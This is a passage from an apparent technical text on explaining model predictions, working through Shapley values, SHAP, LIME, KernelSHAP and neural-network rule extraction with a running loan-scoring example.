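φ*ᵢ* = Σ [|*T*|! (*d* − |*T*| − 1)! / *d*!] × [*v*(*T* with *i*) − *v*(*T*)]

where *d* is the number of features, |*T*| is the number of features in *T*, and the sum runs over every coalition that leaves out *i*. The second bracket is what *i* adds to coalition *T*. The first is the share of orders in which exactly the features in *T* come before *i*. With three features, this weight is 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each single feature and 1/3 for the pair. Income's share is therefore 27.5/3 + 35/6 + 27.5/6 + 35/3 = 31.25, as before.

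### The axioms

Shapley proved that no other formula satisfies four conditions, or *axioms*:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the whole gap.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every coalition get equal shares.
- Dummy: a feature that adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing.
- Additivity: if a value function is the sum of two others, each feature's share is the sum of its shares in those two.

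The proof, which Sarpong and Commey sketch, breaks a value function into pieces. Each piece has a fixed value when every feature in some group is present, and is zero otherwise. Ana's gap consists of 27.5 points from income alone, 7.5 from savings alone and another 7.5 that require both. Features outside a group get no share of its piece, by the dummy axiom, and those in the group get equal shares, by symmetry and efficiency. By additivity, a feature's total is the sum of its shares across the pieces, so income gets 27.5 + 3.75 = 31.25.

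Additivity is the least obvious of these conditions. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, quote a game theory textbook that calls it "mathematically convenient" and less innocuous than the others. Without it, other rules satisfy the remaining conditions, such as dividing the gap equally among all features that are not dummies, which would give Ana's income and savings 21.25 points each.

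Kumar and colleagues accept that additivity suits models that are sums. In a linear model with independent features, a feature's Shapley value is its weight multiplied by the difference between its value and its average, as most people would expect. But if a model multiplies independent features that each average zero, every feature gets the same share, even if one has a value of 10 and another 0.1.

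### From game theory to SHAP

Statisticians were the first to use this kind of averaging on models, to divide the variance a regression explains among its features. Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko applied the Shapley value to single predictions in 2010. They divided the difference between a classifier's output for one case and its expected output among the features, and estimated the shares by sampling because there were too many coalitions to evaluate.

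In 2017 Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations. Several existing methods, including LIME, explain a prediction as a constant plus one number for each feature, and Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values satisfy three conditions for explanations of this form. The constant and the numbers must add up to the prediction, and a missing feature must get zero. Under the third condition, *consistency*, a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much to every coalition as before. Importance scores based on the gains at a tree's splits can violate consistency. Lundberg and Lee also introduced KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values for any type of model by fitting a weighted linear model.

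Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness theorem takes the value function as given, and researchers have proposed many. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) argues that this makes the uniqueness result meaningless in practice, since analysts who all use "the" Shapley value can get very different answers for the same prediction. Lundberg and Lee themselves defined SHAP with the conditional value function, but for most models they computed the interventional one as an approximation.

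### When a feature the model ignores gets credit

The *conditional* rule fills in unknown features with values consistent with the known ones. In these data, everyone in the richer district has a high income, so someone who knows that Ana lives there can infer that she does too. Her expected score is then 65, even though the formula does not use postcode. The table shows what each rule gives for every coalition of Ana's features.

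| Known features | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| Income | 65 | 65 |
| Savings | 45 | 45 |
| Postcode | 37.5 | 65 |
| Income and savings | 80 | 80 |
| Income and postcode | 65 | 65 |
| Savings and postcode | 45 | 80 |
| All three | 80 | 80 |

Under the conditional rule, whichever of income and postcode comes first gets all the credit for the information they share. Income comes before postcode in three of the six orders and gets 27.5, 27.5 and 35 points in those, an average of 15 over all six. Postcode also gets 15. Savings get 12.5, slightly more than before, because they now come after the information about income in four orders instead of three. Postcode therefore gets as much credit as income and more than savings, even though the model ignores it.

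These shares also depend on which columns the analyst includes. If the lender deletes postcode from the table, the model returns the same scores, but the conditional shares change to 31.25 for income and 11.25 for savings. Income gains the 15 points that went to postcode and another 1.25 from savings. Kumar and colleagues derive this effect for any duplicated column. They point out that if one of the two columns held a sensitive feature, such as ethnicity, two fairness audits of effectively the same model could produce different numbers.

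### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers often describe this as a choice between explanations that are "true to the model" and explanations that are "true to the data". Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend the interventional rule on causal grounds. They distinguish an applicant's real properties from the values in the model's input fields. Income may influence where people live, but the input fields are what cause the model's output, and changing one field does not change the others. To find the effect of the income field, an analyst should therefore set it to Ana's value and draw the other fields from their usual distribution, without adjusting them to fit. The analyst does not need to know how income and postcode are related in the world. Janzing and colleagues conclude that Lundberg and Lee's approximation was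 right and their definition wrong, so trying to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional values more accurately is a mistake.

The conditional rule also has practical problems. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on ten features of 442 diabetes patients to predict how the disease would progress. Training gave seven of the features zero weight, but the conditional rule, applied to the training data, gave them non-zero scores. When they added a tiny amount of noise to the data, all ten features got identical scores. The noise made every value unique, so any one value identified the patient, and whichever feature was added first was credited with the whole gap. Averaging over patients with similar values reduces the problem, but the scores then depend on how similar the analyst requires them to be.

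The main objection to the interventional rule is extrapolation. Its scores depend partly on the model's output for the same impossible rows that permutation importance uses, such as high-income applicants in the poorer district. Kjersti Aas, Martin Jullum and Anders Løland preferred the conditional rule for this reason in their work on risk management. Kumar and colleagues describe a model with two features and a third column that holds their product. Almost any replacement value in the third column contradicts the other two. They also cite an attack by Dylan Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminate against real people but behave differently on the artificial rows, so the explanations look fair.

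Two variations on the loan formula show what each rule responds to. The first, 10 + 40·*P* + 30·*P*·*S*, uses postcode in place of income. The second adds the term 100·*I*·(1 − *P*) to the original. Neither changes the score of any real applicant.

| Ana's shares | Income | Savings | Postcode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional, original formula | 31.25 | 11.25 | 0 |
| Interventional, postcode in place of income | 0 | 11.25 | 31.25 |
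| Interventional, with the added term | 56.25 | 11.25 | −25 |
| Conditional, all three formulas | 15 | 12.5 | 15 |

The interventional shares differ between the three formulas, even though the formulas agree on every real applicant's score. That helps an engineer who wants to know what the software does with each field. It is a drawback for anyone who cares only about applicants who could exist, because a penalty of 25 points for living in the richer district has no bearing on any of them. The conditional shares depend only on the scores of real applicants, so they cannot show which column the formula uses. They suit an auditor looking for *redlining*, the practice of refusing service to whole neighbourhoods, who may want to know whether postcode carries the information behind a decision even if the model never uses it.

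Kumar and colleagues call the choice a catch-22, since an analyst must either model how the features depend on one another or query the model where it has no data. In 2019, Christopher Frye and colleagues suggested one way to avoid this, which is to use causal knowledge and count only the orders in which causes come before their effects. If income determines postcode, income is always added first and postcode gets no credit. But this method requires knowing which feature is the cause, and the scores change with that judgement.

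For models of tabular data, Sarpong and Commey recommend reporting interventional scores by default and discussing conditional ones where the correlation is structural, as when one column is a function of another. This is reasonable for questions about the model itself, but in the loan example it is simpler and more informative to treat income and postcode as one player. The pair then gets 31.25 points and savings get 11.25, whichever rule and whichever of the three formulas the analyst uses. The results agree exactly because the two columns are identical and independent of savings. With looser correlations, the rules would still disagree after grouping, though usually by less.

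### What the average is an average of

An analyst can also compare Ana with one other applicant instead of with the average, filling in unknown features with that person's values. Sundararajan and Najmi call this *Baseline Shapley* and favour it, partly because it never gives credit to a feature that the model ignores. The table shows Ana's shares when she is compared with each kind of applicant, and postcode's share is 0 in every case.

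| Compared with | Gap | Income | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income, no savings (Ben) | 70 | 55 | 15 |
| Low income, savings | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| High income, no savings | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| High income, savings (like Ana) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 42.5 | 31.25 | 11.25 |

The bottom row is identical to the interventional result. The 31.25 points for income summarise comparisons in which income explains all of the gap, most of it or none of it. Kumar and colleagues argue that people usually want to know why one thing happened rather than a particular alternative, and that the average is a poor stand-in for that alternative because it may match no possible case. In the loan example, the average score is 37.5, which nobody receives.

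Because the reference is a population, a feature's share also depends on how unusual its value is. Sundararajan and Najmi consider a model that adds two independent features, each of which can be 1 or 2. If both are 2 for the person in question, the feature for which 2 is rarer gets the larger share, although the model treats the two alike. They see this as a failure of symmetry. Janzing and colleagues reply that the unequal split is sensible, because a value further from its average does more to explain why the prediction differs from the average prediction. Their reply is convincing if that difference is what we want to explain. It also follows that Ana's explanation could change when the lender's other customers do.

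Shapley values do not show what would happen if someone changed a feature. Ben's score is 27.5 points below average, and the interventional rule attributes −23.75 of that to his income and −3.75 to his savings. But building up his savings alone would leave his score at 10, while raising his income would add 40 points. Neither share predicts the effect of the change, because each averages over situations that are not Ben's. Kumar and colleagues give an example in which even the direction is misleading. Their model's output is 2 − (*x* − 1)², where *x* has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. A person with *x* = 1 gets a Shapley value of +2, which might suggest raising *x* further, but the output is already at its maximum. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that features irrelevant to a decision can even receive higher Shapley values than relevant ones.

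Firms use many versions of Shapley values in practice, and an analyst who keeps the software's default setting is using one of them. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) compared eight versions that are fast enough for production systems such as fraud detection in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*. Two use a fixed reference point, either zero or the mean of each column. One draws missing values uniformly from each feature's range. Two draw them from real data without regard to the known features, either together from one row or separately for each column. One is conditional, and two use cases with the opposite decision as the reference. The versions fell into groups that ranked features similarly, and the version with the zero reference did not agree with those based on real data.

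### Interactions

A list with one number for each feature cannot show whether the features interact. The formula −5 + 62.5·*I* + 22.5·*S*, which has no interaction, gives Ana a score of 80 and has an average of 37.5. Her Shapley values are 31.25 for income and 11.25 for savings, the same as under the original formula, so she cannot tell from her explanation which formula the lender uses. Yet the new formula adds 22.5 points for savings whatever the applicant's income, while the original adds 30 points if the applicant has a high income and nothing otherwise.

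The information disappears when the Shapley value divides the 7.5 points that appear only when both features are present. Ko (2025) proves the general version in *STRIDE*, a preprint on explaining tabular models. A prediction can be written as an average, plus an effect for each feature, plus a further effect for each pair, each group of three and so on. Dividing each effect equally among its members and adding up each feature's shares gives scores that satisfy the Shapley axioms. An analyst who wants to see the interactions can skip the division and report 27.5 points for Ana's income, 7.5 for her savings and 7.5 for the two together.

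An *interaction index* does this systematically. Sarpong and Commey describe the *Shapley–Taylor index*, which scores every group of features up to a size the analyst picks. With a maximum size of one, it reduces to the ordinary Shapley value, and with a maximum of two, it gives Ana the three numbers above. Raising the maximum takes more computing time and makes the explanation harder to read. A model with 30 features has 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three, and few people could use an explanation that long.

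Ko's method is meant to reduce computing time by estimating the effects directly, without going through the coalitions. On ten public data sets, it ran between 0.6 and 9.7 times as fast as a standard SHAP program for trees, and the effects it found reproduced on average 93% of the variance in the model's predictions. When Ko removed the strongest interaction from a model of Californian house prices, the share of variance that the model explained on new data fell by 0.023, which suggests the interaction was real and not noise in the explanation. However, the theory assumes independent features, and latitude and longitude, both features in that model, are strongly correlated in California. The effects of such pairs therefore partly reflect unrealistic combinations, such as houses in places where there are none.

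### The cost of exact scores

The Shapley formula requires a value for every coalition, and each extra feature doubles the number of coalitions. With 3 features there are 8 coalitions, with 20 about a million, and with 30 about a billion. Each value is an average over many predictions. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for the direct calculation at around 20 features. The conditional rule takes even more computation, because each coalition requires its own estimate of how the missing features depend on the known ones.

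A fast method for computing exact Shapley values for every possible model is unlikely to exist. Shapley values add up to the prediction minus the average, so anyone who could compute them quickly could also compute the average quickly. Suppose all features are independent coin flips and the model is a logical formula that outputs 0 or 1. The average is then the share of all 2*ᵈ* inputs for which the formula outputs 1. Counting those inputs is a standard *#P-hard* problem, and nobody knows an algorithm for such problems that avoids exponential time in the worst case. Computing exact Shapley values for arbitrary formulas is at least as hard. This argument does not apply if the analyst averages over a fixed sample of rows, because that average is easy to compute, but the direct calculation still goes through 2*ᵈ* coalitions.

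Trees are an exception because their averages are simple. A tree gives the same output to every row that ends in the same leaf, so the value of a coalition is

*v*(*T*) = Σ (share of filled-in rows that reach the leaf) × (output of the leaf)

where the sum runs over the leaves. Whether a row reaches a leaf depends only on the features that the tree tests on the way there. *TreeSHAP*, which Lundberg and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses this structure. It moves down the tree and keeps a compact record at each branch of what coalitions of every size would contribute, so it never has to list them. By additivity, the scores for a forest or a boosted model are the sums or averages of the scores for its trees.

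The running time grows in proportion to *T*·*L*·*D*². Here *T* is the number of trees, *L* the number of leaves per tree and *D* the depth. For 1,000 trees with 64 leaves each and a depth of 6, that is about 2.3 million steps, however many columns the table has. This speed helps explain why SHAP became popular for boosted trees.

TreeSHAP has an interventional version, which uses a set of background rows, and a *path-dependent* version, which needs no extra data. When a tree tests a feature whose value is unknown, the path-dependent version follows both branches and weights them by the share of training rows that went each way. Its designers meant it to estimate the conditional values, but Kumar and colleagues note that it cannot credit a column that the trees never test, because the trees contain no information about it. On a tree that tests income and then savings, it gives Ana's postcode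 0 points, although the postcode's true conditional share is 15. An auditor who chose this version to detect stand-ins for a sensitive feature could miss one.

### How certain the scores are

For models other than trees, most programs estimate Shapley values from a random sample of orders or coalitions, so the scores vary from run to run. With randomly sampled orders, the variance is inversely proportional to the sample size, so halving the typical error takes four times as many orders. Sarpong and Commey ask researchers to report the sample size, the random seeds and an estimate of the variance along with the scores.

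TreeSHAP has no sampling error of this kind, but an exact score for a model trained on few cases can still be unreliable. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) replaces each score with a range. The method adds a small number of hypothetical cases with unknown outcomes to the leaves of a tree. If a leaf has *N* cases, *n* of them in the class of interest, and *m* unknown cases are added, the leaf's output could lie between *n*/(*N* + *m*) and (*n* + *m*)/(*N* + *m*).

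This range carries over to the scores because each Shapley value is a weighted sum of the leaf outputs. In the loan example, the Shapley value of Ana's income is −0.5 times the output for low-income applicants, plus 0.125 times the output for those with a high income and no savings, plus 0.375 times the output for those with a high income and savings. With outputs of 10, 50 and 80, this gives 31.25 again. Suppose a tree of the same shape predicts the chance of repayment, and its last leaf contains only five past customers, three of whom repaid. Two unknown cases could put that leaf's output anywhere from 3/7 to 5/7, which moves income's Shapley value by about 11 percentage points. If the leaf contained 500 customers and 300 had repaid, the same two cases would move it by only 0.15 points.

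The user chooses the total number of unknown cases but need not say which leaves they fall into. Zhu and colleagues' cautious version finds the distributions over the leaves that give the lowest and highest value of each score, and a milder version averages over random distributions. Both keep the tree's structure and the share of rows reaching each leaf fixed. The ranges therefore cover uncertainty about the outputs but not about the splits, which often change when the training data change slightly. A forest retrained on a few more applicants might test postcode where it used to test income, and the interventional scores could then fall well outside the range.

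## Fitting a simple model around one prediction: LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) describes how the model's output changes among cases close to Ana's, whereas a Shapley value compares her with the lender's other customers. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) proposed fitting a simple model, usually a linear one, to the complex model's outputs near the case and presenting the simple model's coefficients as the explanation. A search reported in *Green LIME* (2025) found that by December 2024, more than 1,000 articles had the method's full name in their title, abstract or keywords. The main difficulty is deciding which cases count as close, because different choices lead to different explanations of the same prediction.

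### The procedure

1. Make many altered copies of the case by changing some of its features.
2. Run the complex model on each copy and record the output.
3. Give each copy a weight, which is smaller the further the copy is from the original.
4. Select a few features and fit a linear model to the outputs, so that errors on heavily weighted copies count most.
5. Read the coefficients as the effects of those features.

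In symbols, the explanation is the simple model *g* that minimises

Σ π(*z*) × [*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*)]² + Ω(*g*)

where *f* is the complex model, the sum runs over the copies *z*, and π(*z*) is the weight of a copy. The last term, Ω, penalises complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues used it to rule out any linear model with more than *K* features. Finding the best *K* features exactly would take too long, so they selected them with the *lasso*, a kind of regression that sets weak coefficients to zero, and then refitted the model by least squares. The weights come from an exponential *kernel*, π(*z*) = exp(−*D*²/σ²), where *D* is the distance from the original case. The *kernel width* σ controls how quickly the weights fall. Other simple models also fit this scheme, and the same team later proposed Anchors, which gives if-then rules instead of coefficients.

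The simple model can use different features from the complex model. For text, it can use the presence or absence of each word, and for images, whether each patch is visible or greyed out. For tables, the standard program divides every numerical column into four bins with equal numbers of training cases. To make a copy, it picks a bin at random for each column and draws a value from inside it. The linear model's only inputs are whether each value is in the same bin as the original, so each coefficient applies to a condition such as "income is between 20,000 and 35,000". Because the program draws each column separately, it produces impossible rows when columns are correlated, as permutation importance does.

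The user chooses how to alter the case and how to measure distance, and sets the number of bins, the kernel width, the number of features *K* and the number of altered copies. With 5,000 copies, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction from a forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop.

### Ana's score at different distances

Suppose an analyst applies LIME to Ana's score of 80, using income and savings. If all four combinations of the two features count equally, the best linear fit is

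2.5 + 55·*I* + 15·*S*

This gives 72.5 for Ana and misses all four scores by 7.5 points. The slopes are each feature's average effect over all applicants. Ben would get the same line, so this explanation is not local.

In the version of LIME for tabular data, a copy that differs from the original in *m* features gets a weight of exp(−*m*/2ν²), where ν is the kernel width. Narrowing the kernel changes the least-squares fit.

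| Kernel width | Weight of a copy with one change | Income slope | Savings slope | Miss on Ana's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very wide | 1 | 55 | 15 | 7.5 |
| 1.06 | 0.64 | 58.3 | 18.3 | 4.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 66.4 | 26.4 | 0.4 |
| Close to 0 | Close to 0 | 70 | 30 | 0 |

In the last row, the slopes are what Ana would lose if only her income or only her savings changed. For Ben, a very narrow kernel gives slopes of 40 for income and 0 for savings. Every row of the table uses the same lender's model and differs only in what counts as "near".

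The second row uses the program's default width, which is 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns, according to the code in *lime tabular*. The version for the programming language R uses the square root itself, which is a third wider, according to the online book chapter *Chapter 13 LIME and Neighborhood*. Even the narrower default is hardly local. With four bins, a typical copy falls into a different bin from the original in three-quarters of its columns, and it gets a weight of 0.51 however many columns the table has. A copy that differs in every column still gets a weight of 0.41.

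### The original experiments

Ribeiro and colleagues first tested LIME on models whose important features they knew. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees to classify reviews of books and DVDs, limiting each model to ten words per review. On average, LIME found more than 90% of the words the models used. In a second test, they marked a quarter of the features as untrustworthy and simulated a user who distrusted any prediction that changed when those features were removed. LIME identified trustworthy predictions better than the three alternatives on both sets of reviews and for all four types of model.

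The researchers also tested whether explanations could expose a model that had learned the wrong thing. A support vector machine sorted posts from internet newsgroups into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those came from the atheism group. On web pages about the same subjects, the model's accuracy was only 57.3%. A second version, trained after the researchers had removed many misleading words, scored lower on the newsgroup posts (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%).

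The researchers recruited people online who knew something about religion but were not machine learning experts, and showed them explanations of both models' predictions. Each person saw six documents with up to six highlighted words each. People were good at picking the better model with every explanation method, including a simple baseline that removes words until the prediction changes. They did better with LIME, and better still when an algorithm chose the documents so that the explanations covered as many important words as possible.

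In another experiment, people marked words for deletion from the worse model, and the researchers retrained it. Each sequence of three rounds took just under 11 minutes of people's time and removed about 200 words, and accuracy on the web pages rose. The participants could do this because anyone can tell that "Posting" has nothing to do with religion. The relevance of a column in a medical or financial table may be much harder to judge.

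### Huskies and wolves

In the paper's best-known experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a logistic regression to tell wolves from huskies in photographs, using features from an image network. They chose 20 training pictures so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further pictures, the model predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

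They then showed ten predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning. Eight predictions were correct, and the two wrong ones were for a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the model and how they thought it worked. They answered again after seeing the same pictures with LIME's explanations, which highlighted the patches that had most influenced each prediction. Three evaluators judged whether each answer mentioned snow or the background.

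| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the model | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations probably helped, since 13 more students named the flaw. But the experiment had no comparison group that looked at the pictures a second time without explanations, and nearly half the students had already suspected the snow. It also didn't include a sound model, so the drop in trust does not show that LIME helps people tell good models from bad ones. The flaw was also easy to show as a highlighted patch. Ribeiro and colleagues note that LIME with image patches could not explain a model that calls any sepia-toned picture "retro", because the tone is not in any particular patch.

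### What the coefficients measure

LIME's coefficients can mislead even when the model being explained is linear. In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) analysed a slightly simplified version of LIME mathematically and checked the results by simulation. One of the models they explained was 10*x*₁ − 10*x*₂, which ignored eight other features. With a kernel width of 1, the coefficients were about 11.4 for *x*₁ and −4.1 for *x*₂, although the two features have effects of equal size. With a width of 0.53, the coefficient of *x*₂ vanished. LIME correctly gave the unused features coefficients close to zero.

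The same researchers analysed the program's default settings in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020). They proved that with enough copies the coefficients settle on fixed values, and worked out what those values are. For a linear model, the coefficient of a feature is

weight × (average value in the case's own bin − mean of the averages in the other bins)

Suppose a feature is spread evenly from −10 to 10, the model gives it a weight of 6, and the case has a value of 1. With four bins, the averages are −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5, and the case is in the third. The other three averages have a mean of −0.83, which is 3.33 below the average of the case's bin, so the coefficient is 6 × 3.33 ≈ 20. With five bins, the case falls in the middle one. Its average and the mean of the others are both 0, so the coefficient is 0. Garreau and von Luxburg showed this effect in a linear model with ten features,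 where going from four bins to five brought every coefficient close to zero.

Binning also gives two cases the same explanation if they fall in the same bin for every feature, even if the model gives them quite different outputs. A small change that crosses a bin boundary can alter the explanation sharply. In the four-bin example, moving the value from 1 to −1 changes the coefficient from 20 to −20, although the model's output falls by only 12 points.

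For nonlinear models, the kernel width can change a coefficient's sign. Garreau and von Luxburg saw this in a model trained on data about wines, where one feature appeared to lower the prediction at some widths and raise it at others. Very narrow kernels do not solve the problem in practice, because the program adds a small penalty for large coefficients. When the altered copies have almost no weight, this penalty pulls every coefficient towards zero.

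Tree models cause a further problem because LIME's default distance counts only how many columns fall in a different bin. A copy at the far end of one column is therefore treated as being as near as one just across the bin boundary. Garreau and von Luxburg trained a tree on a formula that was flat except for one bump. For cases far from the bump but within its range on one feature, LIME gave that feature a large positive coefficient, although changing it slightly would not have changed the prediction. They expect this to be less visible in tables with many columns, where such alignments are rarer.

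### Differences between runs

Because LIME draws its copies at random, two runs on the same case can give different coefficients. In Ana's case with equal weights, the standard deviation of each slope between runs is about 15/√*N* points for *N* copies, or 1.5 points with 100 copies and 0.2 with 5,000. The slopes vary here only because the line misses each score by 7.5 points. If the scores lay exactly on a line, every run with enough different combinations would find that line. With numerical columns, differences between values in the same bin add further variation.

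*Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of proposed improvements, lists stability as one of five kinds of problem, along with locality, fidelity, interpretability and computing time. It points out that users who see an explanation change may not know whether LIME or the model caused the change. Researchers often deal with instability by repeating the calculation. *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (2025), for example, ran LIME 20 times on each case.

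Repeated runs can also be used to measure the variation. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) computes the rank correlation between the coefficients of each pair of runs, which is 1 if both put the features in the same order, and averages the results. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) instead checks whether the scores of two features are far enough apart to rank them reliably. Its stability values for LIME changed little with the number of runs, but on one data set five runs made the features look more clearly separated than they were.

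The proposed repairs deal with different sources of error. More copies or more runs reduce the random variation, as Garreau and von Luxburg's proof predicts, but need more computing time. *Green LIME* uses the statistical theory of experimental design to choose the copies, to get more information from fewer of them. Neither approach sets the kernel width. In 2020, Giorgio Visani and colleagues proposed choosing it by trading off two criteria, but *Green LIME* still describes the question as open. It adds that a reasonable width is difficult or even impossible to specify without knowing the shape of the complex model, and users usually need an explanation because they do not know that shape.

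*Regional Explanations* (2026) still lists kernel width, unrealistic copies and variation between runs among LIME's limitations. It also finds that LIME has trouble identifying which features matter locally when a model uses different formulas in different regions. In such a case, averaging 20 runs would make the coefficients more stable, but they would still be wrong.

### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee described in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) as linear LIME combined with Shapley values, differs from ordinary LIME in its targets, its weights and a constraint. The regression has one data point for every set of known features, and its target is the average output for that set, as defined by the value function. The weight of a set of *k* features out of *d* is

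(*d* − 1) / [C(*d*, *k*) × *k* × (*d* − *k*)]

where C(*d*, *k*) is the number of sets of that size. The formula gives infinite weight to the empty set and the full set. The constant must therefore equal the average output, and the shares must add up exactly to the gap between the prediction and that average.

For Ana, the targets under the interventional rule are 37.5 with nothing known, 65 with income, 45 with savings and 80 with both. KernelSHAP chooses the shares *b* for income and *c* for savings that minimise

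(37.5 + *b* − 65)² + (37.5 + *c* − 45)², subject to *b* + *c* = 42.5

Without the constraint, the shares would be 27.5 for income and 7.5 for savings, which add up to 35. The constraint requires another 7.5 points, and since the two squared errors have equal weight, each share rises by 3.75. The resulting shares, 31.25 for income and 11.25 for savings, are Ana's Shapley values.

These numbers are closely related to the equal-weight LIME fit. Its slopes, 55 and 15, measure how much the score changes when a feature goes from 0 to 1, while Shapley values compare Ana with the average applicant, who is halfway between. So halving the slopes gives the matching contributions, 27.5 and 7.5. LIME leaves the last 7.5 points of Ana's score unexplained, and KernelSHAP divides them equally between the two features.

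With more features, the weights differ greatly from LIME's. With ten, for example, a set with one or nine known features has 70 times the weight of a set with five, whereas LIME's weights fall steadily as a copy gets further from the case. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) notes that different weights give different coefficients. Lundberg and Lee had compared the two kernels in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) and found that the choice of kernel significantly affects how much credit features get for non-linear effects.

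Software cannot use infinite weights, and it cannot go through every set when there are many features. *shapr* (2025), a package for R and Python, replaces the infinite weights with a large constant such as a million and draws a random sample of sets, favouring those with high weights. The estimates approach the exact Shapley values as the sample grows, according to *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* (2024). An analyst using KernelSHAP therefore doesn't have to choose a kernel width, but still has to choose a value function.

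### Signs of an untrustworthy fit

Ribeiro and colleagues suggested showing users an estimate of how well the simple model fits the altered copies. Although a poor fit is a clear warning, a good fit can be misleading. The equal-weight line for Ana explains 94% of the variance in the four scores, yet its slope for savings is only half of the 30 points she would lose without them. The individual errors are more informative, because the line is too low for applicants with both advantages or neither and too high for those with only one, which indicates an interaction.

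If a coefficient changes a lot when the analyst halves or doubles the kernel width, it reflects that width as much as the model, and if it changes sign, it is unsafe to report as a reason. The same applies to a feature that disappears when the number of bins goes from four to five. If two features swap places between runs, their order is unreliable, as with importance rankings, though using more perturbed copies of the input may settle it.

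The copies also need checking. If LIME draws income and postcode independently and weights every copy equally, half of the copies are impossible applicants. Adding the term 100·*I*·(1 − *P*) to the loan formula then raises income's slope from 55 to 105 and lowers postcode's from 0 to −50, although no real applicant's score changes.

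## Extracting rules from a network's weights

LIME and Shapley values use only a model's outputs. In a small neural network, researchers can also read every weight, and from the late 1980s many tried to turn the weights into if-then rules like the ones MYCIN printed. Such rules would describe the network's behavior in all cases, whereas a LIME explanation covers a single prediction. Gallant published a method in 1988, as did Saito and Nakano, and a large literature followed over the next twelve years. In their 1995 *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, Robert Andrews, Joachim Diederich and Alan Tickle argued that this work was needed because trained networks might never reach their full potential without some way of explaining their outputs.

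### The 1995 taxonomy

Andrews, Diederich and Tickle sorted the methods by how much they use the inside of the network. *Decompositional* methods write rules for each unit, based on the weights of its incoming links, and then combine those rules. *Pedagogical* methods treat the network as a black box and look for rules that connect its inputs directly to its outputs. *Eclectic* methods combine the two approaches. DEDEC, for example, uses the weights to rank the features and then learns rules from selected cases.

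The survey also proposed judging the rules by their fidelity, accuracy, consistency and comprehensibility, four criteria that Zhou (2004) summarises in *Rule Extraction*. Rules are consistent if different training runs yield rules that classify new cases the same way. Comprehensibility depends on how many rules there are and how many conditions each contains. Tickle, Andrews and colleagues (1998) noted in *Truth will come to light* that most methods still dealt with feedforward networks, in which signals travel only from inputs to outputs.

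A network for the loan example shows how the first two approaches differ. Suppose it has a single unit, which approves an applicant if the weights of the features with a value of 1 add up to more than a threshold of 10. Savings have a weight of 8. Income and postcode have a weight of 4 each, because their columns are identical and training split the weight equally between them. Ana's total is 16, so she gets a loan. Applicants with only savings, or only a high income and the matching postcode, have a total of 8 and are refused.

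RULENEG, a 1994 pedagogical method described in Duch's *Understanding the data*, changes one input of a case at a time and builds a rule from only the inputs whose change alters the network's decision. If Ana had no savings, her total would fall to 8 and the network would refuse her. If only her income or only her postcode changed, her total would be 12 and the network would still approve her. The resulting rule is "approve anyone with savings", which is wrong for every low-income applicant with savings. RULENEG misses the role of income because postcode can substitute for it. This relationship is easy to see in the weights.

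### SUBSET

The simplest decompositional method looks for sets of conditions that guarantee a unit's total exceeds its threshold, whatever the other inputs are. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, call this approach SUBSET. It tests single inputs, then pairs, then larger sets, and finally deletes any rule that a more general one covers. In the loan network, no single weight exceeds the threshold of 10, but savings and income together give 12, as do savings and postcode. SUBSET therefore finds two rules: approve anyone with savings and a high income, and approve anyone with savings who lives in the richer district.

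These rules describe the network exactly, including its decisions for combinations of inputs that no real applicant has. With a threshold of 14, the network would make the same decision for every real applicant, but SUBSET would find only one rule, which requires savings, a high income and an address in the richer district. The training data cannot show which threshold is better, so even exact rules can describe how the network extrapolates beyond the data.

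Inputs with negative weights appear in the rules as conditions that must be false. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, gives the example of a unit with five inputs, weights of 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, and a threshold of 9. It has three rules:

- *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃ are true.
- *x*₁ and *x*₂ are true and *x*₅ is false.
- *x*₁ and *x*₃ are true and *x*₅ is false.

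The number of possible rules grows exponentially with the number of inputs. A rule can require each input to be true, require it to be false or leave it out, so *n* inputs give 3*ⁿ* possible rules, or about 3.5 billion for 20 inputs. The sign of each weight shows which of the two conditions could help the unit exceed its threshold, so a rule needs only to include that condition or leave the input out. This reduces the number to 2*ⁿ*, about a million for 20 inputs, but each further input still doubles it.

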